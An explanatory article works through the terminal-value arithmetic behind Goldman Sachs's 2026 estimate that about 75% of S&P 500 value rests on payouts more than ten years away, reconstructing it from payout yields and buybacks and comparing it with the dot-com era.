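# Goldman Sachs's 2026 estimate that 75% of S&amp;P 500 value rests on profits more than ten years away

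## What is terminal value, and why does most of a share's worth lie more than ten years away?

Terminal value is the part of a valuation that comes from cash expected after the explicit forecast period, the years for which an analyst forecasts each year's cash separately. That period is often ten years, and for most companies terminal value is the larger part of the total. In April 2026, strategists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that profits expected more than ten years ahead account for about 75% of the equity value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The Reuters journalist Siddarth S (2026) reported the estimate in *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets*.

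Equity value is what a company's shares are worth. Enterprise value adds the company's net debt (its borrowings minus its cash) to measure the whole business, whether shareholders or lenders financed it. A company with shares worth $80 billion and net debt of $20 billion has an enterprise value of $100 billion. Goldman's percentage refers to equity value, so the relevant cash is what shareholders receive through dividends and share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from holders who want to sell.

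### Discounting and the dividend discount model

A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime and next year's might never arrive. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors require for waiting and taking that risk. At 8%, $108 due in one year is worth $100 now. To value a payment due in t years, investors divide it by (1 + r)^t. At 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth $46.32 today, and $100 due in thirty years only $9.94.

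A share entitles its owner to payouts with no end date. The dividend discount model, which John Burr Williams set out in 1938, values the share as the sum of all those payouts, each discounted to today. With D₁ for next year's payout, D₂ for the payout after that and so on, the price is:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The same sum applies to someone who plans to sell in a few years, since the buyer will pay for the payouts still to come.

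Nobody can forecast every year to infinity. Aswath Damodaran, in *Closure in Valuation*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, gives the standard way out: forecast the cash for a limited number of years, then add a single figure for everything afterwards. With ten forecast years, this two-stage form of the model is:

P = [D₁/(1 + r) + … + D₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰] + [D₁₁/(r − g)]/(1 + r)¹⁰

Here g is the long-term growth rate, the yearly rate at which payouts grow from year eleven onwards. The expression D₁₁/(r − g) is the sum of an infinite series. At the end of year ten, the next payout, D₁₁, is a year away and worth D₁₁/(1 + r). Each later payout is bigger than the one before it by a factor of 1 + g, but waiting another year divides its value by 1 + r. Each is therefore worth (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before it, and the series adds up to D₁₁/(r − g), provided that g is smaller than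 r. This is the value at the end of year ten, so dividing it by (1 + r)¹⁰ gives the value today.

The formula works only when g is below r. As g approaches r, the terminal value rises towards infinity, and once g exceeds r the formula gives a meaningless negative number. In *Terminal Value*, Damodaran sets a stricter limit, the growth rate of the economy, because a company that grew faster than that for ever would end up larger than the economy. US output grew by 6.67% a year between 1954 and 2015, including inflation. In practice, he prefers to cap g at the yield on government bonds, which averaged 5.93% over the same years and tends to move with inflation and growth.

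*Implied Equity Duration* (Dechow, Sloan and Soliman, 2004) gives a practical reason for ending the detailed forecast at ten years. Fast-growing companies slow down and unusually profitable ones become less so, and most of this change happens within ten years. After that, using one growth rate for all companies is a tolerable simplification. The ten-year cutoff is still a convention, and a different horizon gives a different terminal value.

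### The terminal share

Goldman's 75% is a terminal share, which is the terminal value, discounted to today, as a percentage of total value. The arithmetic is simplest when payouts grow at the same rate g from the first year, because the constant-growth formula then gives the total value as well: P = D₁/(r − g).

By year eleven the payout has grown ten times over, so D₁₁ = D₁(1 + g)¹⁰. The terminal value in today's money is therefore D₁(1 + g)¹⁰/(r − g), divided by (1 + r)¹⁰. Dividing that by the total value cancels both D₁ and r − g, and what remains is short:

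terminal share = ((1 + g)/(1 + r))¹⁰

If a share will pay out $3 next year, with a discount rate (r) of 8% and payout growth (g) of 5% a year, its price is $3/(0.08 − 0.05), or $100. The first ten payouts add up to $37.73, or $24.55 after discounting. At the end of year ten the share will be worth $162.89, which is $75.45 in today's money. This terminal value is about 75% of the price. These ordinary assumptions reproduce Goldman's figure without a technology boom or a burst of growth.

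A second way of writing the formula is more useful, because it needs less guesswork. The payout yield is the cash returned to shareholders over a year, as dividends and buybacks, divided by the share price. Rearranging P = D₁/(r − g) shows that next year's payout yield, y, equals r − g. Since (1 + g)/(1 + r) is the same thing as 1 − (r − g)/(1 + r), it follows that:

terminal share = (1 − y/(1 + r))¹⁰

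The fraction y/(1 + r) is the part of today's value that comes from next year's payout, 2.78% in the example. The payout after that accounts for 2.78% of what is left, and so on each year. About three quarters of today's value therefore comes from payouts more than ten years away.

The terminal share in this formula depends almost entirely on the yield. The discount rate appears only in the divisor, so changing it from 6% to 10% barely affects the result. The table gives the terminal share for several pairs of assumptions.

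| Discount rate (r) | Growth (g) | Next year's payout yield (y) | Terminal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 3% | 75.4% |
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 75.8% |
| 6% | 3% | 3% | 75.0% |
| 8% | 3% | 5% | 62.2% |
| 8% | 0% | 8% | 46.3% |
| 8% | −5% | 13% | 27.7% |

Growth ranges from 3% to 7% in the top three rows, yet the terminal share barely changes. A terminal share of 75% could therefore mean that investors expect fast growth and demand a high return, or that they expect slow growth and accept a low one. An analyst has to choose a discount rate before calculating the implied growth rate, which is the rate that makes the model's result match the market price.

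Equity duration expresses similar information in years. Dechow and her co-authors borrow the definition from bonds, where duration is the average wait for the cash, with each payment weighted by its present value. The price of a share with a longer duration reacts more strongly to changes in the discount rate. Under constant growth, duration is (1 + r)/(r − g), which comes to 36 years in the central example. Golez and Koudijs (2025), in *Equity duration and predictability*, argue that duration has risen over time, and that the rise helps explain why shifts in the returns investors expect have dominated share price movements since 1945.

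### What the S&P 500 pays out

By a rough calculation, dividends alone yield about 1.1% on the S&P 500, well below 3%. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) put dividends for 2025 at $78.92 per unit of the index. Goldman Sachs (2026) described a year-end target of 7,600 as a 6% rise from the index's level on 24 April, which was therefore about 7,170.

Companies in the index spend more on buybacks than on dividends. In the year to September 2025 they paid $664.9 billion in dividends and spent $1.020 trillion on their own shares, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion* (2025). The total, $1.685 trillion, is about two and a half times the dividends. Multiplying the dividend yield by that ratio gives a payout yield of roughly 2.8%, or 2.9% for the coming year if payouts grow by 5%. With r at 8%, the terminal share is about 76%.

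This is a rough estimate. Its inputs come from different dates, and the buyback total is gross. Companies also issue new shares, many of them to employees, and the money shareholders put in that way should be subtracted from the payout. A lower net payout would raise terminal value's share of the total. Even so, the yield in the central example is close to what the index was actually paying.

Counting only dividends and leaving out buybacks, the share of the index's value beyond year ten would rise to about 90% at the same 8% discount rate. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (Li and Wang, 2023) also counts only dividends. It measures the fraction that the formula needs, the part of market value that comes from the next year's dividends, at 0.57% in March 2000, the peak of the dot-com boom, and a little over 2.2% in March 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis. If each later year's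 dividends made up the same fraction of the remaining value, the terminal share would have been about 94% on the first date and 80% on the second. These percentages are comparable with Goldman's 75% only if Goldman also left out buybacks.

Both ways of counting are valid, and they can give the same price even though they differ on when the cash arrives. An investor who never sells receives only dividends, but buybacks reduce the number of shares, so dividends per share grow faster than the companies' total payout. Shareholders as a group also receive the buyback money, so they get their cash sooner.

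The 5% growth rate is modest by past standards. Dividends per index share rose by 5.5% in 2025 and by an average of about 5.7% a year from 2022 to 2025, and S&P Global puts the growth of the index's total dividends at 7% a year since 1988. But 5% is less modest as a permanent rate. Although it is below the historical growth of the US economy, Damodaran's preferred cap would rule it out whenever government bonds yield less than 5%.

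Payout yield is also related to the forward P/E, the valuation measure investors quote most. The forward P/E is the share price divided by the profit per share expected over the next twelve months. Goldman Sachs put the index's P/E at roughly 21 in late April 2026. If that is a forward P/E, $100 of shares buys a claim to about $4.76 of the coming year's expected profit. For shareholders to receive $3 of that, companies must pay out 63% of their profit and keep 37%.

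According to Damodaran, a company's long-run growth rate equals the portion of profit it reinvests multiplied by the return it earns on that investment. To grow at 5% while reinvesting 37% of profit, companies would need to earn about 13.5% on new investment, year after year. This calculation treats profit and cash as interchangeable and ignores borrowing, but it shows that an assumption about growth is also an assumption about how profitably companies can invest.

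### Why a large terminal share is normal

A company whose payouts never grow but continue forever still has 46% of its value beyond year ten if investors require an 8% annual return. A company with a generous 5% payout yield, growing at 3% a year, has 62% of its value beyond that point. Only a business that is shrinking or expected to close would have a percentage well below these.

Damodaran found that revenue fell over the decade to 2015 at about a quarter of 46,814 listed companies worldwide. For anyone unwilling to assume that payments continue for ever, he suggests other ways to calculate terminal value, including a stream of growing payments that stops after a set number of years. If payouts in the central example end after year forty, the terminal share drops from 75% to 64%, so most of the value still lies more than ten years away. The price falls by about a third, because 32% of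 the original value came from payouts after year forty.

Terminal value as a percentage of market value varies far more for single companies than for the market as a whole. Dechow and her co-authors forecast ten years of a company's cash, discount it at 12%, subtract it from the company's market value and treat the remainder as terminal. For Alaska Air, which was profitable and growing slowly in 1999, the ten forecast years were worth about $440 million against a market value of $686 million, so terminal value made up 36%. The same method gives 121% for Amazon in that year.

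Terminal value can exceed 100% of a share's price when the early cash flows are negative. Amazon was losing money and growing fast, and the forecast had it needing more cash from shareholders than it returned to them until year eight. The first ten years were therefore worth minus 21% of the market price, and the terminal value had to make up for that.

Their method gave an average duration of 15.1 years across 126,870 yearly observations of US companies between 1961 and 1999. They do not convert this into a terminal share, but it corresponds to a little over 70% if payouts are level over the ten forecast years. This is weak evidence about the S&P 500 in particular, because the average weights small and large companies equally and the 12% discount rate is high compared with the examples above. It does suggest that terminal shares of this size were common long before anyone was valuing AI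 companies.

Damodaran (2016) challenges the belief, held by many investors, that a valuation must be unreliable if it relies heavily on terminal value. In his example, a company grows at 2% a year, shareholders require an 8% return, and 75.14% of the company's value lies beyond year five. That is almost the same percentage as Goldman's, even though the company grows slowly and the cutoff is five years instead of ten. Moving the cutoff to year ten lowers the figure to 56%, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows where the forecast period ends.

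His defence is that shareholders have earned most of their return from rising prices, and the terminal value is in effect the price at which an investor could sell at the end of the forecast period. For US shares between 1928 and 2015, price gains made up 67% of the return over one-year holding periods and 70% over ten-year ones. Between 1996 and 2015, the figures were 82% and 85%.

The comparison is looser than he suggests, because the two quantities tend to rise together but are not equal. In the central example, price growth supplies 5 of the 8 percentage points of yearly return, or 62.5%, while the terminal share is 75%. He also compares price gains with dividends alone, and leaving out the cash companies spent on buybacks may explain part of the increase after 1996. The algebra of the constant-growth model supports his conclusion better than the return history does.

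Damodaran also warns against treating the near future as unimportant because so much of the value lies beyond it. The terminal value starts from the profit the company has reached by the end of the near-term forecast. In one of his examples, the long-term growth rate stays at 2%, but adding ten percentage points to yearly growth in the first five years raises the terminal value from $1.38 billion to about $2.01 billion, with new investment earning just what shareholders require. When near-term profits disappoint, the terminal value usually shrinks too.

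The terminal share does not show whether a price is right. Investors who expect too much growth pay too much, and even a small error in g can make them overpay by a lot. But at a price of $100 and a payout of $3, the formula gives a terminal share of 75% whether or not the growth they expect arrives.

A terminal share that is high relative to its own past is a better reason to worry. Li and Wang found that when the US market's value was unusually large relative to the value of the next year's dividends, returns over the following year tended to be poor. Their measure explained 15% of the variation in yearly returns in data they had not used to fit the relationship, which is a strong result for this kind of forecast. Dechow and her co-authors found that, among individual companies, shares with long durations also earned lower average returns. They suggest that investors with long horizons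 may knowingly accept a lower return on such shares, or that investors may be too optimistic about companies whose profits are still far away.

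## What did Goldman Sachs measure, and how?

Goldman Sachs sent the estimate to clients on Monday 27 April 2026, in a research note from a team of strategists led by Ryan Hammond. The full note is available only to clients, and outsiders know it through press reports. An early Reuters story, dated 28 April, gave the note's release day as Thursday. A later version, Siddarth S's *AI disruption puts focus on long-term value of US equities*, changed this to Monday. GMT Eight's *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026), the fullest public account, also gives 27 April.

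### The question behind the note

Investors spent the first months of 2026 worrying about what AI would do to software companies. The AI developer Anthropic had launched tools that automate work such as marketing and data analytics. By late April the S&P 500's software and services index was down about 17% for the year, and the selling had spread to other industries that own few physical assets. Yet analysts' forecasts of near-term profits had held up.

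When share prices fall but near-term forecasts do not, investors have either lowered their expectations for later years or started to demand a higher return. GMT Eight favours the first explanation, and the arithmetic is plausible. Goldman's figure for high-growth companies is that 84% of their value lies more than ten years away. Suppose the same is true of a software company whose value falls by 17%. If the cash expected in the first ten years stays the same, investors have cut the company's terminal value by about a fifth.

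Hammond's team had looked at long-term growth expectations before. Fortune (2025) reported in September that clients were asking the team whether US share prices reflected too much optimism. The team considered an extreme case in which the biggest spenders on AI, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, cut their investment back to 2022 levels. It calculated that if long-term growth estimates also returned to their early 2023 levels, the index's valuation multiple would fall by 15% to 20%. The risk in that case was a drop in AI spending, but by April 2026 investors feared that AI would work well enough to take customers from established companies.

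### What Goldman reported

Both Reuters versions give the 75% estimate and place it near its highest level in 25 years. GMT Eight describes the method as an "adjusted" dividend discount model with a ten-year forecast period. In its breakdown, terminal value makes up roughly 84% of enterprise value for high-growth companies, 72% for the S&P 500 as a whole and 59% for low-growth companies. The note also estimated how much these values would fall if investors expected slower long-term growth.

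Two Reuters stories describe the 75% slightly differently. The earlier one equates terminal value with profits expected more than ten years ahead. The later one describes it as a company's worth beyond the next ten years, based on estimated earnings. A dividend discount model counts only payouts, which are smaller than profits, so counting profits instead would change the result considerably.

In the same week, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, Ben Snider, published the bank's forecast that the index would reach new highs, with earnings per share rising 12% in 2026 and 10% in 2027. Hammond's team was describing how much of the index's price depends on the distant future, not telling clients to sell. The team expected uncertainty about that future to last for at least several quarters, and wrote that the threat of disruption would probably be a "persistent overhang until later stages of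 AI adoption".

### Why the index has two percentages

For the S&P 500 as a whole, GMT Eight puts terminal value at both 75% of equity value and 72% of enterprise value. These figures can both be right, because a dividend discount model counts only shareholders' cash, so all of its terminal value belongs to shareholders. For example, if the companies have a combined enterprise value of 100 and net debt of 4, their shares are worth 96. If payouts after year ten are worth 72, that is 72% of enterprise value and 75% of equity value.

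This explanation is an inference, since neither Reuters nor GMT Eight explains the difference. It requires relatively little debt: S&P Global put the index's market value at over $60 trillion in 2026, so net debt in the same proportion would be about $2.5 trillion. Because both percentages are rounded, anything between about $1.7 trillion and $3.4 trillion would fit.

The explanation is weaker if Goldman valued whole companies, including the cash that goes to lenders, because part of the terminal value would then belong to the lenders. If enterprise value is 100 and companies keep a constant debt of 4 at 5% interest, about 2.5 of the debt's value comes from payments after year ten. That leaves shareholders with 69.5 of terminal value out of a total of 96, which is still 72%. Net debt would have to be about 22% of enterprise value, or some $17 trillion, to raise the share to 75%.

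Goldman may also have calculated the two percentages for different groups of companies. Analysts often leave banks out of enterprise value figures because borrowing is part of a bank's ordinary business, so its net debt isn't a useful measure. Or one percentage could describe the index's total value and the other an average company. The three-point gap makes little difference to the argument about the index, but it could matter more for the breakdown by growth. If low-growth companies had net debt equal to 10% of their enterprise value, the same conversion would raise their figure from 59% of enterprise value to 66% of equity value.

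### What the public accounts leave out

Reuters and GMT Eight do not give Goldman's discount rate or the payout growth rates it assumed for the first ten years and afterwards. They also do not say whether it counted buybacks as payouts. GMT Eight does not explain how the strategists sorted companies into high-growth and low-growth groups, or what they "adjusted" in the model. Common adjustments they could have made include adding buybacks to dividends, subtracting the money companies raise by issuing new shares, and adding net debt to arrive at enterprise value.

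GMT Eight gives one clue to the method. It reports that Goldman compared companies by their implied long-term growth, which an analyst can find only by working backwards from the market price. If Goldman calculated the terminal share in the same way, the 75% is the share of market value left after subtracting ten years of discounted payouts. Dechow and her co-authors calculated their figures for Amazon and Alaska Air this way.

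A terminal share calculated as a remainder depends on the current price, the payouts in the first ten years and the discount rate, so it requires no assumption about growth after year ten. Public data give a good idea of the price and the payouts.

### Working back to 75%

The constant-growth formula becomes even simpler when the payout yield uses the past year's payout instead of next year's. If D₀ is the past year's payout, the price is D₀(1 + g)/(r − g), and the yield on past payouts, y₀ = D₀/P, is (r − g)/(1 + g). Adding 1 to both sides gives 1 + y₀ = (1 + r)/(1 + g), which is the fraction in the terminal share formula turned upside down. Therefore:

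terminal share = 1/(1 + y₀)¹⁰

As long as payouts grow at a constant rate, calculating the terminal share requires only the past year's payouts and the current price, not the discount rate or the growth rate.

According to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025), companies in the S&P 500 paid out 1.17% of their market value in dividends and 1.79% in buybacks in the year to September 2025, a total of 2.95% after rounding. Putting 2.95% into the formula gives a terminal share of 74.8%, while using the dividend yield alone gives 89%.

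The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that Goldman counted buybacks. If "about 75%" means any figure that rounds to 75, the yield on past payouts must be between 2.85% and 2.99%. The dividend yield is less than half that.

The formula assumes that payouts grow at one rate for ever, which Goldman may not have done. A fairer test lets payouts grow at one rate for ten years and treats the rest of the price as terminal value, without specifying what happens later. With g₁ as the growth rate in the first ten years, and q standing for (1 + g₁)/(1 + r), the terminal share is:

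terminal share = 1 − y₀(q + q² + … + q¹⁰)

Faster growth in the first ten years now lowers the terminal share, because shareholders receive more of a fixed price early on.

This test can also account for the new shares companies issue, which gross buyback figures ignore. The United States taxes net buybacks, meaning purchases minus new shares, at 1%. S&P Dow Jones Indices puts the tax for the four quarters to September 2025 at $8.74 billion, which implies net buybacks of about $874 billion, against gross buybacks of $1.020 trillion. Adding dividends to net buybacks gives a net payout yield of 2.70%.

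The table shows the terminal share for different definitions of payout, using an 8% discount rate and market values from September 2025. In the last row, all operating profit counts as payout.

| Cash counted | Past year's yield | Terminal share if it grows 5% a year for ten years | If it grows 7% | If it grows 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends only | 1.17% | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Dividends and net buybacks | 2.70% | 77% | 74% | 70% |
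| Dividends and all buybacks | 2.95% | 75% | 72% | 67% |
| All operating profit | 3.79% | 67% | 64% | 58% |

Counting only dividends gives figures that are far too high. Dividends would have to grow by more than 22% a year for a decade to bring the figure down to 75%, and they grew by 5.5% in 2025. Treating all profit as payout gives a figure that is too low unless profits stop growing for ten years, which would contradict Goldman's own forecast for 2026 and 2027. It also counts some profits twice, because it includes both the profits that companies reinvest and the later profits that this investment produces.

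Both middle rows can produce 75% with ordinary growth rates, so the calculation doesn't show whether Goldman used gross or net buybacks, or what discount rate it used. With all buybacks counted and 5% growth for ten years, the terminal share is 72% at a 6% discount rate and 77% at 10%. The discount rate matters more here than in the constant-growth formula because the payouts for the first ten years are now fixed, and a higher rate makes them worth less.

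The growth assumed for the first ten years also changes the later growth that a given terminal share implies. If payouts grow by 5% a year for ten years, the price in the third row requires growth of about 4.9% a year after that. If they grow by 10% a year instead, the same price requires only 2.6% afterwards. An investor might doubt that payouts can grow by 4.9% a year forever but readily accept 2.6%. Without Goldman's forecast for the first decade, readers cannot tell from its 75% estimate which of these rates the market price implied.

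Hammond's team could hardly have reached 75% for the US index by counting only dividends as payouts, unless it changed the model in some other large way. The one reason to doubt that it counted buybacks too is that Goldman's strategists do not always do so. In a ten-year forecast for global shares, a Goldman team led by Peter Oppenheimer included buybacks in earnings growth, which it put at about 6% a year, and treated only dividends as a separate source of return. That is a legitimate way to forecast returns per share.

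### Did the yield still hold in April 2026?

The September 2025 yields were seven months old when Goldman published its note, and share prices had risen since. Dividing the same $1.685 trillion of payouts by a market value of $60 trillion gives a yield of 2.8% and a terminal share of about 76%. But payouts were rising too, and S&P Dow Jones Indices expected dividends to grow by a mid-single-digit percentage in 2026, which would take them to about $0.7 trillion.

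Buybacks grew faster, rising 15% from a year earlier to $825.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. These figures are from the market research firm Birinyi Associates, as reported in 金融界's *鲁宾称2026年前三季度标普500成分股公司回购8254亿美元，创同期历史新高* (2026), a brief computer-generated item on a Chinese financial news site. At that pace, buybacks would total $1.1 trillion for the year. Dividends bring the sum to $1.8 trillion, or 3% of $60 trillion. With 3% as the coming year's yield, the terminal share is again about 75%.

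That figure could be slightly too high. Birinyi's total for the first three quarters of 2025 must have been about $718 billion, while S&P Dow Jones Indices counted $777 billion for the same months. Investors in April also did not know how much companies would spend, but they had reason to expect a lot. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in early May that companies would probably authorise a record $1.55 trillion of buybacks in 2026. Companies often spread authorised buybacks over several years or do not complete them, so this total does not measure the year's payout.

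AI spending also affects the calculation. Siddarth S put the 2026 AI budgets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at around $600 billion, enough to squeeze their cash flows. Alphabet and Meta have cut buybacks while spending more on AI, as 金融界 also reported. If companies in the index had paid out $100 billion less in the year to September 2025 and share prices had stayed the same, the constant-growth formula would give a terminal share of 76.0% instead of 74.8%.

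A higher terminal share can therefore come from lower payouts today as well as from rising share prices. If a company cuts payouts to invest more and its share price stays the same, investors are relying more on the future, since they expect the investment to pay off later. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether investors have become more excited or companies have started to spend more.

### High-growth and low-growth companies

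The breakdown by type of company fits the same arithmetic. Under constant growth, terminal shares of 84%, 72% and 59% correspond to yields on past payouts of about 1.8%, 3.3% and 5.4%. These are yields on enterprise value, so they are only roughly comparable with shareholders' yields, but US companies' yields span an even wider range. The next table applies the constant-growth formula to late-2025 yields for several sectors from S&P Dow Jones Indices.

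| Sector | Dividends and buybacks as a share of market value | Terminal share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer discretionary | 1.76% | 84% |
| Information technology | 1.94% | 83% |
| Utilities | 3.15% | 73% |
| Real estate | 3.72% | 69% |
| Communication services | 4.03% | 67% |
| Financials | 4.21% | 66% |
| Energy | 7.06% | 51% |

Technology companies and consumer discretionary companies, which sell goods and services people can put off buying, are close to Goldman's 84% for high-growth companies. Banks and other financial companies fall between its figures for the index and for low-growth companies, and energy companies fall below both.

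Sectors are a poor substitute for Goldman's groups, however. Communication services includes Alphabet and Meta, which together spent about $100 billion on buybacks in the year to September 2025. Their large payouts lower the sector's terminal share, although few investors would call either company slow-growing. A high payout yield also implies slow growth in the formula, but a very profitable company can pay out a lot and still grow quickly.

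The 72% average covers companies in very different positions. By Goldman's figures, cash from the next ten years makes up 16% of a high-growth company's enterprise value and 41% of a low-growth company's. If both lost all their business after year ten, the low-growth company would keep more than twice as large a share of its value. This difference is why coverage of the note focused so heavily on software companies, whose customers might switch to AI tools within a few years.

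### Advice to company managers

Goldman also found that only 5% of S&P 500 companies, or about 25, had discussed financial measures more than five years ahead on recent quarterly earnings calls, in which managers take analysts' questions about results. Even these companies' forecasts may have stopped well short of year ten.

Most of the 25 were utilities and real estate companies, according to GMT Eight. These companies can make long forecasts more easily than most businesses because they own assets that last for decades, and regulated prices or long leases often fix much of their income in advance. By the arithmetic above, technology companies get a larger share of their value from profits after year ten, but their managers seldom talk about that period.

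Goldman urged managers to say more about how large their markets could become, how fast they expect to grow and how profitable they expect to be, even though long-term forecasts are uncertain. Such guidance could help where managers know something investors do not, such as how many customers have signed long contracts. It would help less with software investors' worries about AI, because software companies' managers do not know what AI systems will be able to do in ten years and have an obvious interest in sounding confident.

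Perhaps for that reason, Goldman also suggested a signal that costs money, the accelerated share repurchase. A company pays a bank upfront for a large number of its own shares. The bank usually borrows most of them from other investors, delivers them to the company immediately, and then buys shares in the market over the following months to repay the loan. GMT Eight reports that academic studies have found share prices usually rise more when companies announce these deals than when they announce ordinary buybacks.

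The difference makes sense because investors can learn little about any one company from an ordinary buyback. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that 436 companies in the index bought back shares in the year to September 2025. Managers can also slow or abandon an ordinary programme, whereas they commit the cash immediately in an accelerated one. Investment banks, including Goldman, earn money from arranging these deals, so Goldman had a financial interest in the suggestion.

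Goldman acknowledged a drawback: investors may take a large buyback as a sign that a company has run out of good investments, which is especially unhelpful when they already doubt its long-term growth. The strategists suggested combining the buyback with a clear explanation of why managers are optimistic about future growth.

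## How unusual is 75%, and does the dot-com comparison hold?

According to Goldman, 75% is near a 25-year high for the S&P 500. In a passage Siddarth S quoted, Hammond's team called the figure "elevated versus history" and likened it to earlier periods when investors were becoming more optimistic about long-term growth, "including the dotcom boom". Press reports do not give the equivalent figure for 2000 or for an ordinary year, so readers cannot tell from them whether 75% is slightly or far above normal.

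A 25-year window ending in April 2026 begins in April 2001, about a year after the dot-com peak. The terminal share could therefore be the highest in that window and still be well below its level in March 2000. Goldman's comparison is that investors were raising their long-term expectations in both periods, which is a weaker claim than saying shares had become as expensive as they were in 2000.

### What past payout yields imply

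Applying the constant-growth formula to past payout yields gives a rough history of the terminal share. A yearly table from New York University's Stern School of Business lists the index's dividends back to 1960 but its buybacks only from 2001.

Buyback figures for earlier years have to come from another source. In *On the Importance of Measuring Payout Yield*, Boudoukh, Michaely and colleagues (2004) found that buybacks made up between 5% and 15% of total payouts by US companies outside finance until the early 1980s, and nearly 50% by 2003. The estimates below assume that buybacks' share of payouts was 10% in 1980, 25% in 1990 and 50% in 1999. The 2021 yield comes from S&P Dow Jones Indices, and the 2026 row uses the earlier estimate of 2.8% for April.

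**Approximate terminal share of the S&P 500, with the discount rate held at 8%**

| Date | Past year's payout yield | Terminal share | Implied growth at r = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1980 | about 5.3% | 60% | 2.6% |
| End of 1990 | about 5.0% | 61% | 2.9% |
| End of 1999 | about 2.3% | 80% | 5.6% |
| End of 2009 | 3.36% | 72% | 4.5% |
| End of 2021 | 3.45% | 71% | 4.4% |
| April 2026 | about 2.8% | 76% | 5.1% |

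The end of 1999 represents the dot-com peak because the peak came only three months later. The same method gives 78% for the end of 2000, when the index was 10% below its end-1999 level.

The older rows are the least certain. If buybacks were between 15% and 35% of payouts in 1990, the terminal share was between 57% and 65%. If they were 40% of payouts in 1999 instead of half, that year's terminal share rises to 83%. Even the 2021 row depends on the source, since NYU Stern's lower payout figure gives 74%.

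On these estimates, the last year to end with a higher terminal share than April 2026 was 2001, at 77%. That fits Goldman's description of 75% as near a 25-year high. The estimates also suggest that the terminal share was about four points higher at the height of the dot-com boom than in 2026.

NYU Stern's 2025 entry for dividends and buybacks combined, 120.47 per unit of the index, appears to contain buybacks alone. Multiplying the table's dividend figure, 78.51, by S&P's ratio of buybacks to dividends gives exactly 120.47. Taken as listed, the entry implies a terminal share of 84%, higher than in 1999. Adding dividends brings the payout yield to 2.9% and the terminal share to 75%.

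### A few points separate a boom from a normal market

The April 2026 estimate is only four percentage points from the figure for the dot-com bubble, but it is also only four points from the figure for the end of 2009, when the index was recovering from the financial crisis and stood lower than it had ten years before.

The terminal share moves so little because most of a stock's value lies beyond year ten even in ordinary times. If payouts stay the same, prices must rise by about 24% to lift the terminal share from 70% to 75%, and by another 29% to lift it from 75% to 80%. The index in April 2026 was therefore roughly a fifth cheaper relative to its payouts than at the end of 1999. A different definition of buybacks can easily put the estimate off by two or three points, which is much of the difference between a boom and normal times.

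The yearly estimates also change sharply for reasons unrelated to the distant future. At the end of 2007, the terminal share was only 53% by this method, and the index lost 38% of its value the next year, during the financial crisis. Buybacks had raised companies' total payouts to 116% of their profits. Companies could not sustain that, but the formula assumes payouts will grow forever from that level.

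Something similar happened in 2018, when companies increased buybacks after US tax cuts and share prices fell late in the year. S&P Dow Jones Indices put the payout yield at 6.01%, which corresponds to a terminal share of 56%. The rise from that 56% to 75% in September 2025 is nearly as large as the rise between 1980 and 1999. Goldman's series may be steadier, because a model that forecasts payouts separately for each of ten years can treat a surge in buybacks as temporary.

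The prices of dividend futures, contracts that pay whatever dividends the index produces in a given year, provide a check that needs no such assumption. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2025), in *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables*, used these prices to measure how much of the index's value came from each year's dividends. From 2017 to 2023, the first ten years of dividends made up 18% of the index's value on average, leaving 82% for later years. Dividends after year thirty alone accounted for 58%, although that figure depends on assuming constant growth after year ten.

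These percentages count only dividends, so they should be higher than Goldman's. The constant-growth formula, applied to average dividend yields for the same years, gives about 85%. That is within three points of the market's figure, which is close enough to distinguish 1980 from 1999 but not to rank 2026 against 2021 with much confidence.

Counting only dividends also exaggerates the long-term trend. By that measure, the terminal share rose 26 points, from 63% in 1980 to 89% in 1999. With buybacks included, it rose about 20 points, because companies had replaced part of their dividends with buybacks after a 1982 rule gave them legal protection for doing so. Boudoukh and colleagues found that, relative to share prices, total payouts changed far less than dividends over the 1980s and 1990s.

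### Why might the terminal share be high?

Goldman linked the high terminal share to optimism about growth. But the share rises just as much when investors accept a lower return, because the payout yield reflects only the gap between the return they require (r) and the growth they expect (g).

The last column of the table shows how misleading it can be to ignore this. An 8% discount rate is far too low for 1980, because investors wouldn't have bought shares for that return when ten-year US government bonds yielded more than 12%. They must also have expected growth, including inflation, to be much higher than 2.6%.

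The same problem affects the comparison with the dot-com boom. NYU Stern publishes monthly estimates of the implied equity risk premium, the extra return over government bonds that share prices appear to offer. One estimate is 3.71%, which, added to a Treasury yield of 4.11%, gives a required return of 7.8%. At that rate, the April 2026 price implies permanent growth of 4.9%. At the end of 1999, ten-year Treasury bonds yielded more than 6%, so the same premium would have meant a required return of about 10% and permanent growth of 7.5%. If investors in 1999 expected only 5% growth, they were accepting a return about one percentage point above that of government bonds. Either way, the dot-com market was more extreme than a four-point difference in terminal share suggests.

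Low required returns explain the high terminal share in 2021 better than in 2026. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen found that the yield on 30-year US government bonds, after expected inflation, fell from 1.67% at the start of 2005 to a low of −0.54% in 2021. They attribute the market's strong gain in 2020 to falling yields and its drop in 2022 to rising ones. By the end of 2023, yields were back near their 2005 level, yet the terminal share, after falling to 64% in 2022, returned to 71% in 2023 and rose to 75% by September 2025. In 2026, the Miami Herald reported that nominal 30-year yields had passed 5% for the first time since 2007.

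Higher bond yields do not rule out unusually low required returns on shares, because investors may have accepted a smaller premium for holding them. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen found that the effects of bond yields and equity premiums on share prices usually offset each other. Damodaran argues that calling the market overpriced amounts to saying the implied premium is too low. He found that most measures made shares look expensive at the start of 2026, but the premium was in line with the previous 65 years, which is evidence against unusually low required returns.

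That evidence is partly circular, because calculating an implied premium requires a growth forecast. If the forecast is too optimistic, the calculated premium will be too high and overpriced shares will look fairly priced.

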